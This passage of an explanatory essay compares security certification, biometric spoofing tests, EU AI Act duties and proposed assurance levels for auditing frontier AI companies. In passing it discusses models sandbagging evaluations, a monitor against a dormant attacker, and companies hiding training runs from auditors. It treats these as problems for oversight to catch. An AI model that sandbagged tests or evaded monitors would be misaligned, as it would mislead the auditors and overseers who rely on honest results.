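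Common Criteria says the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It also says that several weaknesses with high individual scores may together deserve a lower score, because one can make another easier to exploit. A certified product may have known weaknesses, as long as exploiting them takes a stronger attacker than the certificate covers. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says evaluators don't have to test beyond that strength. It also tells them to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days have passed since their last search when they finish the report.

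The scheme would set a demanding standard for a public chatbot. Anyone can use the service from an ordinary computer, so access and equipment score zero, and so does knowledge if the attack needs only public information. Only time and expertise then add points. If the attacker is a single expert, worth 6 points, VAN.3 would require every successful attack to take more than two months, and VAN.5 more than six months. The time an expert spends developing an attack counts only until someone publishes it. An attack that took an expert three weeks to find scores 10 points, but zero once a layman can download a tool and use it the same afternoon.

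### How laboratories test face and fingerprint systems

Biometric systems recognise people from their faces, fingerprints or other physical features, usually with a learned model. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool the sensor with a fake, such as a mask or a moulded fingertip. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a system's defences against such attacks and how to report the results. Testers measure two kinds of error:

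APCER = attacks the system takes for a real person ÷ all attacks with that type of fake

BPCER = real people the system takes for fakes ÷ all attempts by real people

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. A fake that passes the check for a live person may still be rejected, because it must also match the victim. The impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR, is the share of attacks that get past the whole system. If 4% of masks pass as live and half of those match the victim, the APCER is 4% and the IAPAR is 2%. The Idiap Research Institute's *Attestation Letter* (2025) reports all three rates for a face-verification product. The standard's list of abbreviations on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech database, also includes IAPAR "at the given attack potential", so testers can combine the error rate with a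 measure of the attacker's effort.

*Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports a test in which iBeta, an American laboratory, attacked a camera-based device 150 times with each of five types of fake. None of the 750 attacks succeeded, so the APCER was 0%. By the rule of three, 150 failed attacks with one type put its true success rate below 2%, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 750 attacks gives a limit of 0.4%, but that holds only for an attacker who uses the five types equally often, and a real attacker would choose whichever worked best. At a success rate of 2%, someone with ten independent attempts has an 18% chance of getting through. Repeated attacks with the same few masks aren't fully independent, so the 2% and 0.4% limits are probably somewhat too low.

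The letter omits the BPCER, which is in the full report. Buyers should ask for that report, because a device that rejected everybody would also have an APCER of 0%. iBeta has added the BPCER limits it tests against to its public list of products, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*.

A buyer also needs to know how good the fakes were. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines no levels of difficulty. iBeta set the levels for its own programme, according to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide. Level 1 uses cheap, easily made fakes. Level 2 tests last six to eight weeks and use five types of fake, such as silicone or resin masks, costing up to $300 each, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*. iBeta has since added a harder Level 3, and a product from the company Yoti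 was the first to pass it (Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*).

Testers have an advantage over most thieves because their volunteers cooperate and provide high-quality samples of their own features, as iBeta's *VU Security Levels 1 and 2 Retest Confirmation Letter* (2026) explains. VU Security requested the retest to confirm that its product still conformed. Each confirmation covers only the version that iBeta tested, so a vendor that updates its software can't rely on the old letter.

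The standard covers only attacks at the sensor and excludes the security of the whole system (ISO, 2023). The test therefore doesn't cover an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a forged video directly into the software. A bank that wants to let customers open accounts on their phones needs separate evidence about that attack.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

These schemes work partly because the task is narrow. The tester can see whether a biometric system accepts or rejects a fake. Testers also have a manageable list of attack types and a fixed version of the product. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust the result, because an outside body has checked that the laboratory is competent to perform that particular test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accredits iBeta through its laboratory programme, according to iBeta's *Nubarium PAD Level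 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026). That accreditation covers the laboratory's work and is not a government approval of the product.

A language model accepts almost any text, so testers can't reduce the possible attacks to a short list, such as five types of mask. It may also be unclear whether an answer is harmful. A laboratory could still pay testers to look for attacks and score the ones they find, as under Common Criteria. But two laboratories might find very different attacks, and a developer would have a reason to choose the less inventive laboratory. Models are also updated so often that a version may be out of use before a two-month test ends.

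A public chatbot is also especially exposed to attack. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, sorts risk factors into three categories. The highest category includes being a public online service, worldwide access and unlimited queries, and a chatbot may have all of these.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must protect them against poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial examples. But the article doesn't specify which attacks to test, what resources the attacker has or what success rate is acceptable, so two providers could both claim to comply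 after very different tests.

Most providers of high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as hiring software, may assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often involve an outside body too. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

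Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its own high-risk system by continuing to collect and analyse data on how it performs in use. The article doesn't set a threshold rate of harmful events at which the system must stop. The monitor in Singh's experiments needed such a threshold to limit the harm from a dormant attacker.

Providers were originally due to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). In practice this also delays Article 72, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

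Delays to the technical standards were one of the reasons for the postponement. The European Commission had asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general requirements into procedures engineers can follow, but they missed the original deadline in 2025. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it can presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without an accepted standard, the provider has to justify its own choice of tests.

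The Act also lets a provider presume that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as the certificate covers those requirements. The first such scheme uses Common Criteria. But a certificate for the access controls around a model wouldn't show that the model resists adversarial examples, so the provider couldn't rely on it for that requirement.

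Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring red-teaming. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, so the postponement for high-risk systems doesn't affect them.

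The providers may do this testing themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

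### American states and the White House accord

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, NPR reports. The promise of an outside auditor goes further than the text of Article 55, but the accord is voluntary and no authority can enforce it. A company could also keep the promise by hiring someone to review its documents.

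The table compares the accord with the EU rules.

| Rule | Adversarial testing | Independent examiner | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 15 | Requires protection from attacks but sets no test | For some systems only | System must stay secure throughout its life |
| EU, Article 55 | Required | Not required | Continued duties to reduce risks and report incidents |
| EU, Article 72 | Not required | Not required | Required, by the provider |
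| White House accord | No specific pledge in NPR's account | Pledged | Companies pledge to monitor their own systems |

American states have taken up auditing separately. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public state register and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't require anyone to attack a system, commission an audit or repeat one. Enrolment also doesn't prove that auditors are competent unless the state examines them.

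The word "audit" in such laws can refer to very different kinds of work. One auditor may spend a month attacking a model, while another compares a company's records with its published safety policy. Anyone relying on a state law such as Illinois SB 315 should therefore check which kind of audit it requires, how often, and who chooses the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale that would make such differences visible. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favourable. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the last column shows when the researchers thought each level might become feasible.

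| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, training and testing logs, incident records, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
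| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data and detailed records of computing, with authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments that had not yet begun. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies with frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these companies.

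An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. In a few weeks, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and large gaps between the company's documents and its stated policy. An AAL-2 auditor gathers more evidence directly, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting. But the auditor still samples only a few systems, assuming that they represent the rest and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

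Because of that assumption, the two lower levels can't rule out deliberate deception by the company. An AAL-2 auditor may look for sandbagging by a model and still miss a second model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's best-controlled product but leaves out a riskier internal one. Running more tests on the product the company presents doesn't solve either problem.

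From AAL-3 upwards, auditors try to account for everything the company does, including all its computing. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors, which provide 3 million processor-days in a 30-day month. If the auditor can match only 2.85 million of these to known work, the other 150,000 could have kept 5,000 processors busy all month on a hidden training run. The difference might also be idle time or poor record-keeping, but the auditor now has a reason to ask about it, which the company's own list of models would not have provided.

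AAL-3 still depends on trustworthy monitoring equipment and at least one honest, competent auditor. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a company with large resources tries to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would check one another's work, inspect hardware for tampering and attack the verification system. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying arms control treaties, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion.

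The upper levels also include continuous monitoring, and a certificate would become invalid when something important changed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large the change must be. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its product every week will keep invalidating its own certificate.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Vendors also pay for many Common Criteria evaluations and biometric tests. But those laboratories follow shared methods, and in Common Criteria a national body reviews their work. Frontier AI companies negotiate separate, mostly confidential contracts with their evaluators and can influence the timing and scope of the evaluations and what the evaluators publish.

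OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment, according to its disclosure, as reported by NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

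An auditor may depend on a company without taking a fee from it. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. These disclosures let readers judge the risk of bias, but they don't show that METR softened any result.

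In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies as part of a business relationship, and neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. This access could let an evaluator see far more than SecureBio could in four days. The arrangement would still fall short of AAL-3, which calls for several accredited auditors and payment from a source other than the audited company.

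Brundage and colleagues argue that making the fee independent of the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Financial auditors and other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, the audit firm would need at least $6.7 million in yearly fees to keep that client below 15%. Brundage and colleagues think the threshold may have to be higher for auditors of frontier AI companies because there are so few of these companies. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

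A regulator could instead collect a fee from every company and assign the auditor, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge auditors, and it might come under political pressure itself. An oversight body could also inspect a sample of finished audits. The United States created one for the auditors of listed companies after Enron collapsed, and Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI.

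Strict independence rules could leave too few auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, but that figure covers all kinds of assurance, and third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have worked with the companies being audited before. It seems better to let these people contribute to one technical part of an audit, with their interests disclosed, than to exclude them or put them in charge.

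Accreditation can help here, but less than it does for biometric laboratories. An accrediting body can check an auditor's finances, staff and handling of secrets, but it can't easily check whether the auditor applied the right test, because frontier AI has no widely accepted and detailed audit criteria yet.

### Should the law require outside audits?

Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator who insists on 20 days may now lose the work to one who accepts four, but a legal minimum would apply to both. Companies also could no longer release sooner than their competitors by skipping a thorough audit.

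The main argument against a mandate is that the tests may not be good enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings of a test. If a law bases an official pass on such results, buyers and courts may trust the results more than they should. The cost could also keep smaller developers out of the market. Demand for evaluations could exceed supply, since a team that spends 20 working days on each one can complete only about 12 a year.

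A mandate can also fail because it is badly written, even if the tests are sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The article warns that a poor assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

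These objections are much stronger against a legal pass mark than against rules for conducting audits. Even without a perfect test for sandbagging, lawmakers can guarantee evaluators enough time, the access they need and the right to publish unfavourable findings. They could start with the largest developers, for whom an AAL-1 audit costs little compared with training a model, and extend the rules as more auditors become available. A required pass mark makes more sense for narrow systems with a repeatable test, such as face recognition at a border. For a general-purpose model, it could encourage developers to prepare for the specific attacks in the test, as KataGo's developers did when they trained it against the original ring attack.
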